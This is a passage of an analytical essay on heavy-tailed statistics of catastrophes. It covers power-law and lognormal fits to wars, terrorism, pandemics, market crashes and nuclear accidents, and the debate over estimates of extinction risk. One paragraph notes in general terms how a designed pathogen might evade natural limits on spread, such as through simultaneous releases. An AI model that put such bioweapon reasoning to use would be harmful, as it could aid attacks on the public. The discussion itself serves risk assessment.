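Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that statisticians who discussed the study questioned its assumption that attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti give this doubt some support by citing earlier work in which β ranged from 0.75 to 1.75 over shorter periods. At the lower value, 18% of attacks above a given size would be at least ten times that size, and at the higher value fewer than 2% would. The single β of 1.4 is therefore an average over four decades in which the tail may have changed a good deal.

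| Record | Power law fitted above | β | Share of tail events at least ten times a given size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 (Clauset) | 7,061 battle deaths | 0.53 | 30% |
| Conflicts, AD 1–2015 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 25,000 deaths | 0.67 | 21% |
| PRIO conflicts, 1946–2008 (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1,000 deaths | 0.54 | 29% |
| All Correlates of War conflicts, 1816–2007 (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 3,000 deaths | 0.63 | 23% |
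| Uppsala conflicts, 1989–2014 (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1,000 deaths | 0.64 | 23% |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 (Clauset and Woodard) | 10 deaths | 1.4 | 4% |

The gap between wars and terrorism widens quickly with size. If β is 0.53, as for wars, one in 39 events above a given size in the tail is at least a thousand times that size, compared with one in 16,000 if β is 1.4, as for terrorism.

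### How wars grow

A war can become large because it starts with heavy fighting, because it lasts a long time, or because the fighting intensifies. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, used PRIO's yearly figures for 1946 to 2008 to find out which matters most. They described each war by its deaths in the first year and a series of escalation factors. If x is the number of battle deaths in a year and λ is the escalation factor, then

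x(next year) = λ · x(this year)

Suppose a war kills 5,000 soldiers in its first year, and each later year's toll is the previous year's multiplied by a factor. If the next three factors are 1, 10 and 0.5, the yearly tolls are 5,000, 5,000, 50,000 and 25,000, which add up to 85,000. Without escalation, the war would have killed 20,000 soldiers over the same four years.

In the civil wars, recorded deaths were the same from one year to the next in 44% of cases, partly because PRIO often had only a total for several years and divided it equally. In the other cases, deaths were about as likely to grow by a given factor as to shrink by it, and the factors had heavy tails. In any further year of war, there was a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more.

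Clauset, Walter and colleagues then simulated civil wars. They drew each war's length and first-year death toll from the real data, and drew an escalation factor for each later year from real wars that had reached a similar intensity. The model had no parameters to tune, and it closely reproduced the sizes of actual civil wars. When they left out escalation and multiplied the first-year toll by the length, they got too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

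Clauset, Walter and colleagues also found that once a civil war killed more than about 500 people a year, the fighting tended to decline, and that this tendency was stronger in deadlier wars. Wars between states showed no such tendency. They suggest that this is because a civil war draws on one country's population and rebels have limited means, whereas states can tax, conscript and bring in allies, as they did in 1914. This difference would explain why very large wars are rarer among civil wars than among interstate wars, even though civil wars last longer.

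The evidence on interstate wars is thinner because PRIO's data contained only 22 conflicts that weren't civil wars, too few for a separate model. Clauset, Walter and colleagues therefore used the escalation factors from civil wars, removed the brake, switched to the shorter lengths of interstate wars and multiplied the first-year death tolls by 20. This produced roughly the right distribution, with slightly too few of the very largest wars. Applying two escalation factors per year instead of one closely matched the 95 wars in Clauset's record.

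A modeller who can choose the multiplier and the number of factors can achieve such a match more easily, so it shows only that escalation could have produced Richardson's law. The general idea of escalation is better supported than the details, because several other versions without the brake also gave roughly the right shape, while the version without escalation failed to produce large wars.

The model doesn't settle whether the tail is a power law or a lognormal. Multiplying a starting value by many random factors over a fixed period tends to produce a lognormal. Because wars end after different numbers of years, Clauset, Walter and colleagues expect a related but distinct distribution. The model does support a very wide spread of outcomes. For a hypothetical civil war in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most of the simulated death tolls fell between 1,000 and a million.

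It also doesn't show what happens in wars larger than any on record. No interstate war in the yearly data came close to the Second World War in size, so the absence of a brake on escalation was observed only in much smaller wars. At some point the combatants must run out of soldiers, supplies or people. How escalation behaves at the largest sizes is also the part of the mechanism that matters most for AI, if AI disasters grow by escalation at all.

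### From the largest wars to extinction

Clauset's fit can be extended to eight billion battle deaths. About 54% of wars pass the threshold of 7,061 deaths, and each of those has a 1 in 1,600 chance of reaching eight billion, which is 1.1 million times the threshold. The chance per war is therefore about 3.3 in 10,000. Moving β by one standard error in either direction gives a range from 1.3 to 8.8 in 10,000.

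The political scientist Bear Braumoeller got almost the same number in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). His fitted power law gives each war a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. If a war breaks out every two years, the chance of an extinction-level war before 2100 is about 1.2%. Clare gave some weight to the possibility that the long peace is real and estimated just under 1%.

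Battle deaths exclude civilians, who have historically died in roughly equal numbers, so a war with four billion battle deaths might kill everyone. With β at 0.53, using this lower threshold raises the estimate by a factor of 1.4. The limited size of the population lowers the estimate, probably by a larger factor. A war would be hard to continue after most people had died, and the bounded-tail method cut a comparable probability from 30% to 7%.

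Political scientists have also proposed limits that would take effect earlier. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They thought that public pressure for peace grows as more of the population is drawn in, and that a war can involve only so many allies, weapons and fronts. Clare and Martin weren't fully convinced, because the comparison rested on only 13 wars in the top tenth of the record and governments have sometimes kept fighting through enormous losses. Clare and Martin looked for a technological limit instead and found no strong reason to expect one below extinction, given nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons.

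Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks these estimates are far too high. In 2023 he took the Correlates of War figures for 1816 to 2014, converted each year's deaths into a share of the world population, and fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of years. The median of the 100 best fits was an annual extinction risk from war of about 6 in 100 trillion. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), he used a different list, which covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths, and again found an astronomically low risk when he fitted a power law only to the worst years.

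| Method | Chance of extinction by war, per year |
|---|---|
| Clare's estimate from a power law for whole wars | 1 in 8,000 |
| Power law, deadliest tenth of years, 1816–2014 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Mean of the 100 best-fitting curves, same years | 1 in 760 |
| Median of the same 100 curves | 1 in 16 trillion |
| Power law, 32 deadliest years, 1400–2000 | 1 in 110 billion |

Clare objected to using years as the unit. A major war lasts several years, and each year's deaths depend heavily on the previous year's, so treating years as separate draws overstates the evidence. Grilo replied that years are the right unit for extinction, because a war that killed eight billion people over a century would not cause extinction if births continued. The world population grew during both world wars. He has a point about very long wars, but a war that could end humanity would more likely do so within a few years,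 and the war's total death count would capture that. The first two rows of the table suggest that the unit isn't the main source of disagreement, since a power law gives nearly the same risk whether the unit is wars or years.

Dividing by world population is a separate choice. Clauset argues against it because it assumes that everyone alive adds equally to the violence. Under that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionally deadlier.

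Counting deaths by year rather than by war causes a problem in the 2024 analysis. Its deadliest years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, when the Thirty Years' War was devastating central Europe, so many of the 32 years used in the fit are probably parts of one war. The list of conflicts also misses most early ones outside Europe. Grilo corrected for this using a rough guess by Peter Brecke, who compiled the list, that it includes only 4% of deaths in 1400 and 10% in 1700. The correction multiplies recorded deaths in the years of the Thirty Years' War by 11 or 12. This turns one long, relatively well-documented war into a cluster of extreme years with similar tolls and no deadlier years above them, which looks like a steep tail. The fit to those 32 years implies a β above 4, far outside the range found for whole wars, and I would not put much weight on it.

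The bigger dispute is over how to combine curves that disagree. Grilo used the median to limit the influence of extreme curves. This was reasonable because about one curve in twenty in the 2024 analysis gave a risk near 5% per year, and humanity would almost certainly not have survived from 1400 to 2000 at that rate. But the median depends on how many of the curves in the software have thin tails, which reflects what statisticians have programmed rather than how wars work.

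A better approach is to discard the curves that history contradicts and weight the rest by plausibility. Someone who gives the power law a 10% chance of being right, and treats the risk under every other curve as zero, gets about 1 in 80,000 per year, or 0.12% per century. Clare accepted that he should have allowed for other curves and that his estimate might be ten times too high, which would bring it to about the same figure. He didn't accept the median of 1 in 16 trillion, because a risk that low would require an absurd amount of evidence to overturn.

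Grilo argues more directly against the power law. It implies that a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would have about a 15% chance of going on to kill everyone, which he finds far too high. Clare thought the figure was high but not ludicrous, given how much more destructive weapons have become since 1945.

Weapons are also why Clare doubts that old wars are a fair guide. He thinks the Second World War was so deadly partly because bombers, machine guns and global trade had made deadlier wars possible. About a third of the Correlates of War record dates from before 1900. Cirillo and Taleb similarly argue that a war in ancient Italy could reach Gaul but not Australia, whereas a war in the Middle East today could draw in the whole world. Grilo answers that weapons improved throughout the past six centuries without any clear rise in the share of people killed, and that the area nuclear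 powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962.

Grilo's answer works for wars of the sizes that have already happened, and Aaron Clauset's finding of a stable record supports it. The answer works less well for extinction. For most of the period these records cover, no army could have killed everyone. The true chance of an extinction-level war during that time was close to zero, whatever the fitted curve implied, so the absence of such a war before 1945 is almost no evidence about the chance now. Commenting on Grilo's first analysis, Clauset said that such calculations may be useful as thought experiments but are not science, and that nobody should believe they are accurate at the extreme end of the tail.

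## What the record of pandemics shows

In the figures that Cirillo and Taleb collected, the worst epidemic killed a larger share of humanity than any war. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people in the fourteenth century, out of a world population of about 392 million. That is 35%, compared with about 19% for the worst conflict on their list.

### Seventy-two epidemics

The list contains 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and found a ξ of 1.62. That makes β about 0.62, close to their 0.67 for wars.

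Twenty-five events are too few to estimate the tail precisely. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so β could easily be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.91 (one standard error either way), and two standard errors give a range of 0.38 to 1.7. Random errors in the death tolls matter less. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every toll by up to 20%, ξ stayed above 1 in all 10,000 trials.

The shadow mean, which allows for the limited size of the population, is 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) showed how much such a figure depends on how the curve ends. With β kept at 0.62 and a plain power law above 200,000 deaths, the average was 18.3 million with a sharp cut-off at eight billion and 26.5 million with Cirillo and Taleb's transformation. A curve that fades exponentially from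 around four billion gave 12.5 million, which is below the recorded average.

The first two curves are nearly identical up to a billion deaths, and a list of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless, since the result depends on the chosen curve rather than the data.

### Gaps in the list

Corral (2020) had already examined the list in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*. The list has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Seventeen of the epidemics killed fewer than 10,000 people, and only two of those are in the first half of the list, which runs to 1813. Corral also found that the list omits ten Spanish epidemics between 1283 and 1800 that each killed more than 10,000 people.

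Cirillo and Taleb tried to allow for gaps in the record by deleting up to seven epidemics at random, but that doesn't restore the small epidemics that are missing, and without them the tail looks too heavy. When Corral used only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, his estimate of β barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.33. He thinks this shows only that the shorter list is about as incomplete as the full one.

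Cirillo and Taleb's data list COVID-19 with 133,500 deaths because they finished their paper in April 2020. The disease directly killed some 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, according to *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues. Correcting this entry would lower Corral's β by only about 0.01.

### Why a lognormal passes the same tests

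Corral fitted a power law with β = 0.34 to the 43 epidemics above 33,000 deaths, and a lognormal, cut off below 1,000 deaths, to all 72. The lognormal has μ = 10.43 and σ = 3.60, the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the toll before the cut-off, so one standard deviation multiplies the toll by about 37. Both curves passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with p-values of 0.20 for the power law and 0.94 for the lognormal. The power law's p-value is low because Corral chose the lowest threshold at which the p-value reached 0.20.

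He then drew lists of 72 epidemics from the lognormal and put them through the checks that Cirillo and Taleb had offered as evidence for a power law. The simulated lists behaved like the real one:

- In a tail with a finite mean, the largest event's share of all deaths should shrink towards zero as the list grows. For a lognormal this wide it shrinks so slowly that 72 events don't show it.
- The average excess over a threshold rises with the threshold in a power-law tail whose mean is finite. It rises for the lognormal too. If β is below 1, as Cirillo and Taleb believe, the true average excess is infinite, and the plot has nothing to estimate.
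- The Hill estimator gave a positive ξ, but its formula can't give anything else, so a positive result is no evidence of a power law.

A lognormal can look like a power law because its slope on a log-log plot changes slowly when σ is large. The local tail exponent measures this slope as the β implied by the probabilities of exceeding two sizes. For Corral's lognormal, it is 0.34 between 100,000 and a million deaths, the same as his power-law estimate. It rises to 0.48 over the next tenfold step, then to 0.63 and 0.79 over the two after that.

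Corral's estimate of β also rises with the threshold in the real data, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at about 360,000, and it passes 1 at the highest thresholds, where few events remain. A likelihood ratio test favours the lognormal over a power law whenever the fit includes more than the 21 deadliest epidemics, but the lognormal is not significantly better for those 21 alone. This is weak support for a power law, because the test also couldn't reject a power law for the deadliest events in the simulated lognormal lists, 23 events on average.

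### From a million deaths to eight billion

Suppose an epidemic has killed a million people. Eight billion deaths is 8,000 times as many, so Corral's power law gives a chance of

8,000^(−0.344) = 4.5%

of reaching that toll. For the lognormal, a million deaths lies 0.94 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, and eight billion lies 3.44 above it. The chances of exceeding those points are 17.35% and 0.0294%, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.17%. The two answers differ by a factor of about 27, although both curves pass the same test of fit.

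That factor slightly overstates the ambiguity, because the lognormal fits better on the likelihood ratio test in the range where β is 0.34. The test can't distinguish the two curves among the 21 deadliest epidemics. There the power law has a β of 0.45 and gives 1.8%, so the gap is about tenfold.

| Curve fitted to the 72 epidemics | Chance that an epidemic with a million deaths reaches 220 million | Chance that it reaches eight billion |
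|---|---|---|
| Power law above 33,000 deaths, β = 0.34 | 16% | 4.5% |
| Power law above 364,000 deaths, β = 0.45 | 9% | 1.8% |
| Generalized Pareto above 200,000 deaths, β = 0.62 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Lognormal above 1,000 deaths | 4% | 0.17% |

None of these calculations includes an upper bound, so every curve in the table gives some chance of more than eight billion deaths. Under Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, the third row's 0.5% would become the chance that at least 63% of humanity dies.

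The heaviest of these tails predicts too many very large epidemics, even within the recorded range. It implies that 18% of epidemics with a million deaths should be as large as the Black Death, or about three of the 18 on the list. The lognormal implies about one, which matches the record. With so few events this is only mild evidence, but it supports the same conclusion as the rising β.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether deaths are counted as a number or as a share of the world population. Corral fitted both curves to the shares as well. For an epidemic that has killed one person in 8,000, which is a million people today, the power law gives a 4.3% chance that it will kill everyone, about the same as before. The lognormal gives 1.6%, nearly ten times the earlier figure, because plagues that struck when the world population was smaller become much larger events when measured as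 shares.

Corral doubts that world population is the right divisor, since the plague of Athens could hardly have threatened people outside the Mediterranean. The objection is fair for ancient and medieval outbreaks, but using raw deaths has the opposite fault. It understates the severity of older pandemics, since the Black Death's toll equals less than 2% of today's population. A forecaster who is unsure which count is right shouldn't rely on the 0.17% figure.

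### Epidemics since 1600

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers epidemics from 1600 to 1945. Earlier centuries were left out because their records are sparse. Later years, and epidemics ended by vaccines or effective treatments, were excluded to study how diseases behave when medicine does little to stop them. Of the 395 remaining epidemics, 182 have a known duration and death toll.

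An epidemic's intensity is the number of deaths divided by the world population and by the duration in years. A disease that kills 1% of humanity over ten years has a tenth of the intensity of one that does so in one year. Intensity has no fixed upper bound, because the same deaths can always happen faster. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted the intensity data over almost four orders of magnitude, with a shape parameter ξ of 1.40, so the tail exponent β (1/ξ) is 0.71. Far out in the tail, about 19% of the epidemics that exceed a given intensity are at least ten times that intense.

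The exponent is close to Cirillo and Taleb's, but it describes an epidemic's intensity rather than its total deaths. An epidemic that lasts for decades, as HIV has, can have a huge total but a modest intensity. Marani and colleagues also merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, wherever they occurred, which tends to make the tail heavier.

Marani and colleagues' estimates of how often extreme epidemics occur need more caution. Their paper put the return time of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza at 400 years. But the journal has since published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and revised code on the data page, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), fixes an error and changes the probabilities of occurrence. An earlier conference abstract by the same group estimated that a pandemic killing most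 of humanity would occur at least once in 12,000 years. To kill half of humanity within a year, a disease would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in their record.

### Simulated pandemics

The newest estimates come from simulation. In work that the World Bank published in 2025, Madhav and colleagues generated 100,000 versions of the coming year. Their model starts outbreaks with randomly drawn properties and spreads them through a world with realistic travel, health systems and control measures. For pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses, it gives the following chances that a pandemic of each size will begin in a given year:

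| Deaths, at least | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| 80,000 | 6.8% |
| 1 million | 6.3% |
| 10 million | 4.2% |
| 25 million | 2.6% |
| 100 million | 0.6% |
| 220 million | 0.1% |

This curve is not a power law, because its tail exponent rises with the death toll. The local exponent is only 0.18 between 1 million and 10 million deaths, since two-thirds of the simulated pandemics that kill at least 1 million people kill at least 10 million. It is 0.85 between 10 million and 100 million deaths, and about 2.3 between 110 million and 220 million. A respiratory virus that escapes early control tends to spread worldwide, so few of the simulated outbreaks end at a middling size. The model's limits on spread and lethality make the curve steep at the highest death tolls.

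In the simulation, a pandemic with a million deaths has a 1.6% chance of reaching 220 million, lower than under any of the four fitted curves. The comparison is imperfect because the simulation covers only respiratory viruses, while the historical list includes plague, cholera and HIV. The simulation's steep drop in probability at the highest death tolls also depends on assumptions about how societies would respond to a disaster worse than any they have experienced. Madhav and colleagues say that drastic quarantines could make the outcome much better than their estimates, and that societal collapse could make it vastly worse. Their confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

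Gavi's *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* reports a commission's estimate of a 23% chance, over ten years, of a pandemic with more than 25 million deaths. The World Bank work gives the same figure, so the two should count as one estimate.

The simulated frequencies can also be used to test the fitted curves. Suppose pandemics with at least a million deaths begin at a rate of 6.3% per year. If 4.5% of them kill everyone, as the power law with β = 0.34 implies, humanity has about a 25% chance of dying out from disease each century. With the lognormal, the share that kill everyone is 0.17%, and the chance falls to about 1%. A 25% risk per century is very hard to reconcile with humanity's long survival, even though earlier populations were more scattered. The power law may describe mid-sized pandemics well enough, but it can't hold for the very largest.

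### How epidemics become large

Epidemics vary so much in size because infections multiply. Suppose an epidemic's total toll grows tenfold every month, and every month the epidemic has a 50% chance of ending. Half of the epidemics that reach any given size will then grow to ten times that size, so their sizes follow a power law with a β of 0.30.

More generally, let the toll grow from x₀ at a rate g, and let the epidemic face a constant risk s of stopping. To reach a toll of x it must last for a time ln(x/x₀)/g. The chance of lasting that long is

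S(x) = (x / x₀)^(−s/g)

so β is s/g. Faster growth makes the tail heavier, and a higher risk of stopping makes it thinner.

The power law depends on each epidemic having a constant chance of ending as time passes. If all epidemics lasted equally long and only their growth rates varied, following a bell curve, the tolls would be lognormal. Real epidemics vary in both duration and growth rate. Their chance of ending may also rise as governments respond, or fall as hospitals and supply chains break down.

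Corral doubts the statistical evidence for a power law, but he gives a different reason to expect one. In a simple model, each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, large outbreaks are exponentially rare. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by chance or keeps growing until something outside the model stops it. Outbreak sizes follow a power law, with β = 0.5, only when R equals 1. Corral suggests that R may tend towards 1 in real epidemics because large outbreaks prompt measures that reduce it. He calls the argument highly idealized, and a different pattern of contacts would change the exponent.

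### What stops them

An epidemic's growth slows as people become immune or die. If each case would infect three others in a population without immunity, new infections start to fall once two-thirds of people can no longer catch the disease. But the infections already under way keep spreading it, and in the simplest model about 94% of people are eventually infected. Immunity alone is therefore a weak limit on a highly contagious disease. The death toll depends just as much on the share of infected people who die. To kill everyone, an epidemic would have to infect close to 100% of people and kill close to 100% of those infected.

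People also change their behaviour during a pandemic, which can reduce deaths. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which uncontrolled spread of COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. Corral adds that an outbreak with R near 1 reaches only a small part of the population, so the number of people alive is a poor guide to the largest possible toll. His point applies less to a respiratory virus whose R stays well above 1.

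A disease that kills quickly often spreads poorly. Ebola and related fevers are less likely to spread widely between countries because they make people severely and recognizably ill and pass mainly through direct contact. In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, the once-in-a-thousand-years epidemic of these fevers kills about 2.5 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 220 million worldwide for respiratory viruses. A deadly disease can still spread widely if it kills slowly. Without treatment, HIV kills most of the people it infects, and it has killed tens of millions because infected people can pass it on for years before they fall ill.

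A designed pathogen might escape some of these limits. Natural selection favours spread but doesn't maximize deaths, whereas a designer could aim for both. People might have no immunity from related diseases, and existing vaccines and treatments might not work. An attacker could also release the pathogen in several places at once, which would reduce the chance that it dies out by luck or that health officials contain it early. This would lower s in the formula above and make the tail heavier.

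Other limits would be harder to remove. People would still isolate themselves, probably more strictly if the disease were more lethal, and remote communities would still be hard to reach. The pathogen would keep evolving after its release, and selection would favour variants that spread well whether or not they killed. A designer would have to make a pathogen that works as intended the first time, since no one can test its spread through a whole population in advance.

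Madhav and colleagues excluded deliberate releases and laboratory accidents from their model, and the epidemics in the historical fits were overwhelmingly natural. For an AI-aided attack, these records are therefore better evidence about how populations respond to a contagious disease than about how lethal the disease could be.

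## What financial crashes and technological accidents show

Researchers can measure the tail of market movements far more precisely than the tails of wars and epidemics, because stock exchanges record millions of price changes, while lists of wars and epidemics contain a few dozen large events. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues studied about 40 million five-minute price changes in the 1,000 largest US companies in 1994 and 1995. They divided each change by the share's usual volatility and found a power law that held from two to 100 standard deviations. Its exponent was 3.1 for rises and 2.84 for falls.

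The exponent is labelled α in the paper, but it describes the survival function, so it corresponds to β without conversion. The name "inverse cubic law" comes from this value, since the probability of a price change larger than a given size falls roughly with the cube of that size.

### A power law with a much thinner tail

With β = 3, one in 1,000 events above a given size is at least ten times that size. With β = 0.5, close to Clauset's figure for wars, about one in three are. For events at least a hundred times that size, the shares are one in a million with β = 3 and one in ten with β = 0.5. Market prices are evidence for a much thinner tail, although Scrooge Mcduck's post listed financial disasters alongside plagues and wars.

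The exponent near 3 has held up fairly well. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) gives estimates between 3.1 and 3.3 for daily changes in the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025. In *Financial Return Distributions*, Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż (2021) found that the inverse cubic curve was still a useful reference for price changes over a few minutes or less. They don't consider it a law, because many assets have a different exponent or no power-law tail at all.

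In 2003 Xavier Gabaix and colleagues proposed that trades by large investment funds produce the pattern. Suppose that a trade of volume V moves the price by k√V, and that trading volumes have a tail exponent of 1.5. The price then moves by more than x only if V exceeds x²/k², so

P(price change > x) = P(V > x²/k²) ∝ (x²)^(−1.5) = x^(−3)

Farmer and Lillo replied in *On the origin of power law tails in price fluctuations* that buy and sell orders are correlated over long periods, and that this invalidates the statistical analysis behind the square root. As Watorek and colleagues summarise the reply, the effect of volume on price also differs between markets, and volumes don't follow a power law. Even if the theory is wrong, its algebra shows that an exponent depends on the unit of measurement. The same trades would have a β of 1.5 when measured in shares and 3 when measured in price.

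### Economic disasters

Robert Barro and Tao Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, studied falls of 10% or more in a country's output or consumption per person, using long-run data for 36 countries. They estimated an exponent of about 4. This figure is already β, because Barro and Jin write the density with the exponent α + 1 and report α. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti quote it in a paper that otherwise reports density exponents, which are larger than β by one.

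A country can't lose more than 100% of its output, so Barro and Jin fitted the curve to z = 1/(1 − b), where b is the share lost. A 10% fall gives a z of 1.11, a 50% fall gives 2, and a 90% fall gives 10. If β = 4 held for all falls of 10% or more, about one in ten would reach 50% and one in 6,600 would reach 90%. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation of death tolls also deals with an upper limit on losses.

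The exponents in *Sandpile Economics* (2026) seem to contradict this thin tail, but they can't be compared directly with Barro and Jin's. The paper measures each fall in output by the change in the logarithm of output, and on that scale Barro and Jin's curve is an exponential, which has no heavy tail. It sorts the falls by a measure of economic fragility and finds a β of 0.51 in the most fragile quartile and 1.14 in the most resilient.

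### Dragon kings

A power law suggests that the largest events have the same causes as smaller ones and just grow further. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, argues that some extreme events don't fit the power law followed by the rest because a different mechanism produced them. He calls these events "dragon kings" and links them to tipping points. His six examples include city sizes, epileptic seizures and falls in financial markets.

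In *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers*, Johansen and Sornette measured drawdowns, the total loss from a price peak to the next trough, which can take several days. In October 1987, the Dow Jones fell by 3.8%, 2.4%, 4.6% and 22.6% on four successive trading days. A daily record lists these falls as four events, but together they made up one drawdown of 30.7%.

Johansen and Sornette examined stock indices, currencies, gold and 29 large US companies. A stretched exponential, a curve of the form exp(−(x/χ)^c), fitted about 98% of the drawdowns, but the largest were far more common than it predicted. Among the companies, drawdowns of more than ten standard deviations were about ten times as common as predicted, and those of more than 20 were over 10,000 times as common. The French index had no such outliers, and the Singapore index had only one.

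These drawdowns were outliers from a stretched exponential, which has a thinner tail than any power law. The expected frequency of a crash depends heavily on the choice of curve. In one illustration, Johansen and Sornette use an exponential for daily losses, with falls of at least 4.6% coming about once every six years. Under that curve, a fall of 22.6%, as on the worst day of 1987, should happen about once in 15 trillion years. If the tail beyond 4.6% is instead a power law with β = 3, it should happen about once in 700 years.

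In their second test, Johansen and Sornette compared the real price records with shuffled ones instead of a fitted curve. They shuffled the order of the daily price changes 1,000 times, which kept every bad day but broke up runs of them, and counted the large drawdowns in each version. The real indices, currencies and gold had more large drawdowns than almost all the shuffled versions, at a confidence level of about 99%. The result was weaker for single companies, where only six of 25 passed 98%. They chose the threshold for a large drawdown by looking for the point where the fitted curve from their first test failed, which favours their conclusion. Still, the test is good evidence that bad days in a crash are linked, though it doesn't show that crashes exceed what a power law predicts.

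### How traders fall into step

On an ordinary day traders disagree, and purchases roughly balance sales. In a crash, falling prices cause more selling, which lowers prices further. Some funds follow rules that require them to sell after a loss, investors who have borrowed money have to sell to repay it, and others copy those who are selling. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) restates this explanation, naming herding and leverage as the main drivers. It also reports successful warnings before the US housing peak of 2006 and several falls in Chinese shares, but these are hard to judge without knowing how many false warnings there were.

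*Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2014) gives more detailed evidence from 30-second prices for 20 stock-index futures from 2005 to 2011. More than half of the large drawdowns were runs of moderate falls with no unusually large 30-second fall among them, as the feedback explanation predicts. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, futures on the main US share index fell by 5.7% in four minutes and then recovered most of the loss in three. High-frequency traders amplified the crash but didn't start it.

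Whether a crash is a dragon king also depends on how the analyst defines an event. *Critical Market Crashes* finds that the largest drawdowns are outliers but the largest one-day falls are not, apart from one in October.

### How the test works, and what it can miss

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, proposed a test that needs no estimate of β. The analyst ranks the events from the largest, x₁, downwards and calculates

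w_k = k · ln(x_k / x_(k+1))

for each gap between neighbours. Under a power law, every w_k has the same average, 1/β. The analyst divides the average of the top few by the average of the others, and a ratio far above 1 suggests that the top events don't belong to the same power law. Pisarenko and Sornette count them as dragon kings if chance would produce so large a ratio less than 10% of the time.

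When the record is long and only the largest event is being tested, the chance that a power law would produce so large a ratio between the top two events is roughly (x₁/x₂)^(−β). For that chance to fall below 10%, the largest event must be more than 10^(1/β) times the size of the next. That factor is about 2.2 for a market with β = 3 and about 77 for wars, with β = 0.53. If the Second World War became the second-deadliest war on Clauset's list, the new deadliest would need about 1.3 billion battle deaths to count as a dragon king. The test has almost no power when the tail is this heavy, so we can learn little from the lack of a dragon king among recorded wars.

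The 10% cut-off is also lenient. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were almost six times as deadly as the next deadliest attack, for which the formula gives about 8% with β = 1.4. They would therefore narrowly count as a dragon king, although Clauset and Woodard's method did not class them as an outlier.

The most common objection is that analysts pick the outliers after seeing them. Any long record has a largest event, and someone who tries several cut-offs and several numbers of suspected outliers will often find a combination that passes the test. Pisarenko and Sornette chose both their suspects and the threshold for the fit by looking at the plots. In a list of British cities, their main test classed London as a dragon king only when they used the next five or more gaps for comparison, not when they used two to four. They also classed it as a dragon king on a second test, which compares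 each city with the fitted curve, with a p-value of 0.098. The two tests gave different results for Moscow and St Petersburg. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, asked what a dragon king is and built another test for departures from a power law.

Filimonov and Sornette found further faults in the original test. One enormous event could make it report 10 or 20 outliers, and two enormous events could each keep it from detecting the other. They corrected these faults by testing each suspected outlier separately against the rest of the sample. With the new version, they found 11 dragon kings among the drawdowns of seven of the 20 futures.

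All 11 falls happened on just three dates. Six were in European markets on 7 July 2005, the day of the London bombings, when traders were reacting to news. Two were on 27 December 2010, the first trading day after Christmas. Filimonov and Sornette measured each fall relative to the previous trading day's volatility, so quiet holiday trading may have made these two look larger than they were. The last three were the flash crash, recorded in three US markets. The flash crash is the only one of the three events that clearly supports the theory of runaway feedback.

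### Nuclear accidents

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) applies the same ideas to nuclear power. It collects 216 incidents and accidents and estimates their costs, including damage to property and the economy. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events with a cost estimate combined.

The study is unusual because it looks for the effects of safety reforms. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent from the 1970s onwards, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl in 1986, and the rate settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became extremely heavy, with a β of 0.5 to 0.6. Wheatley and colleagues also found signs of dragon kings, events too large to fit the power law, in both costs and radiation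 releases.

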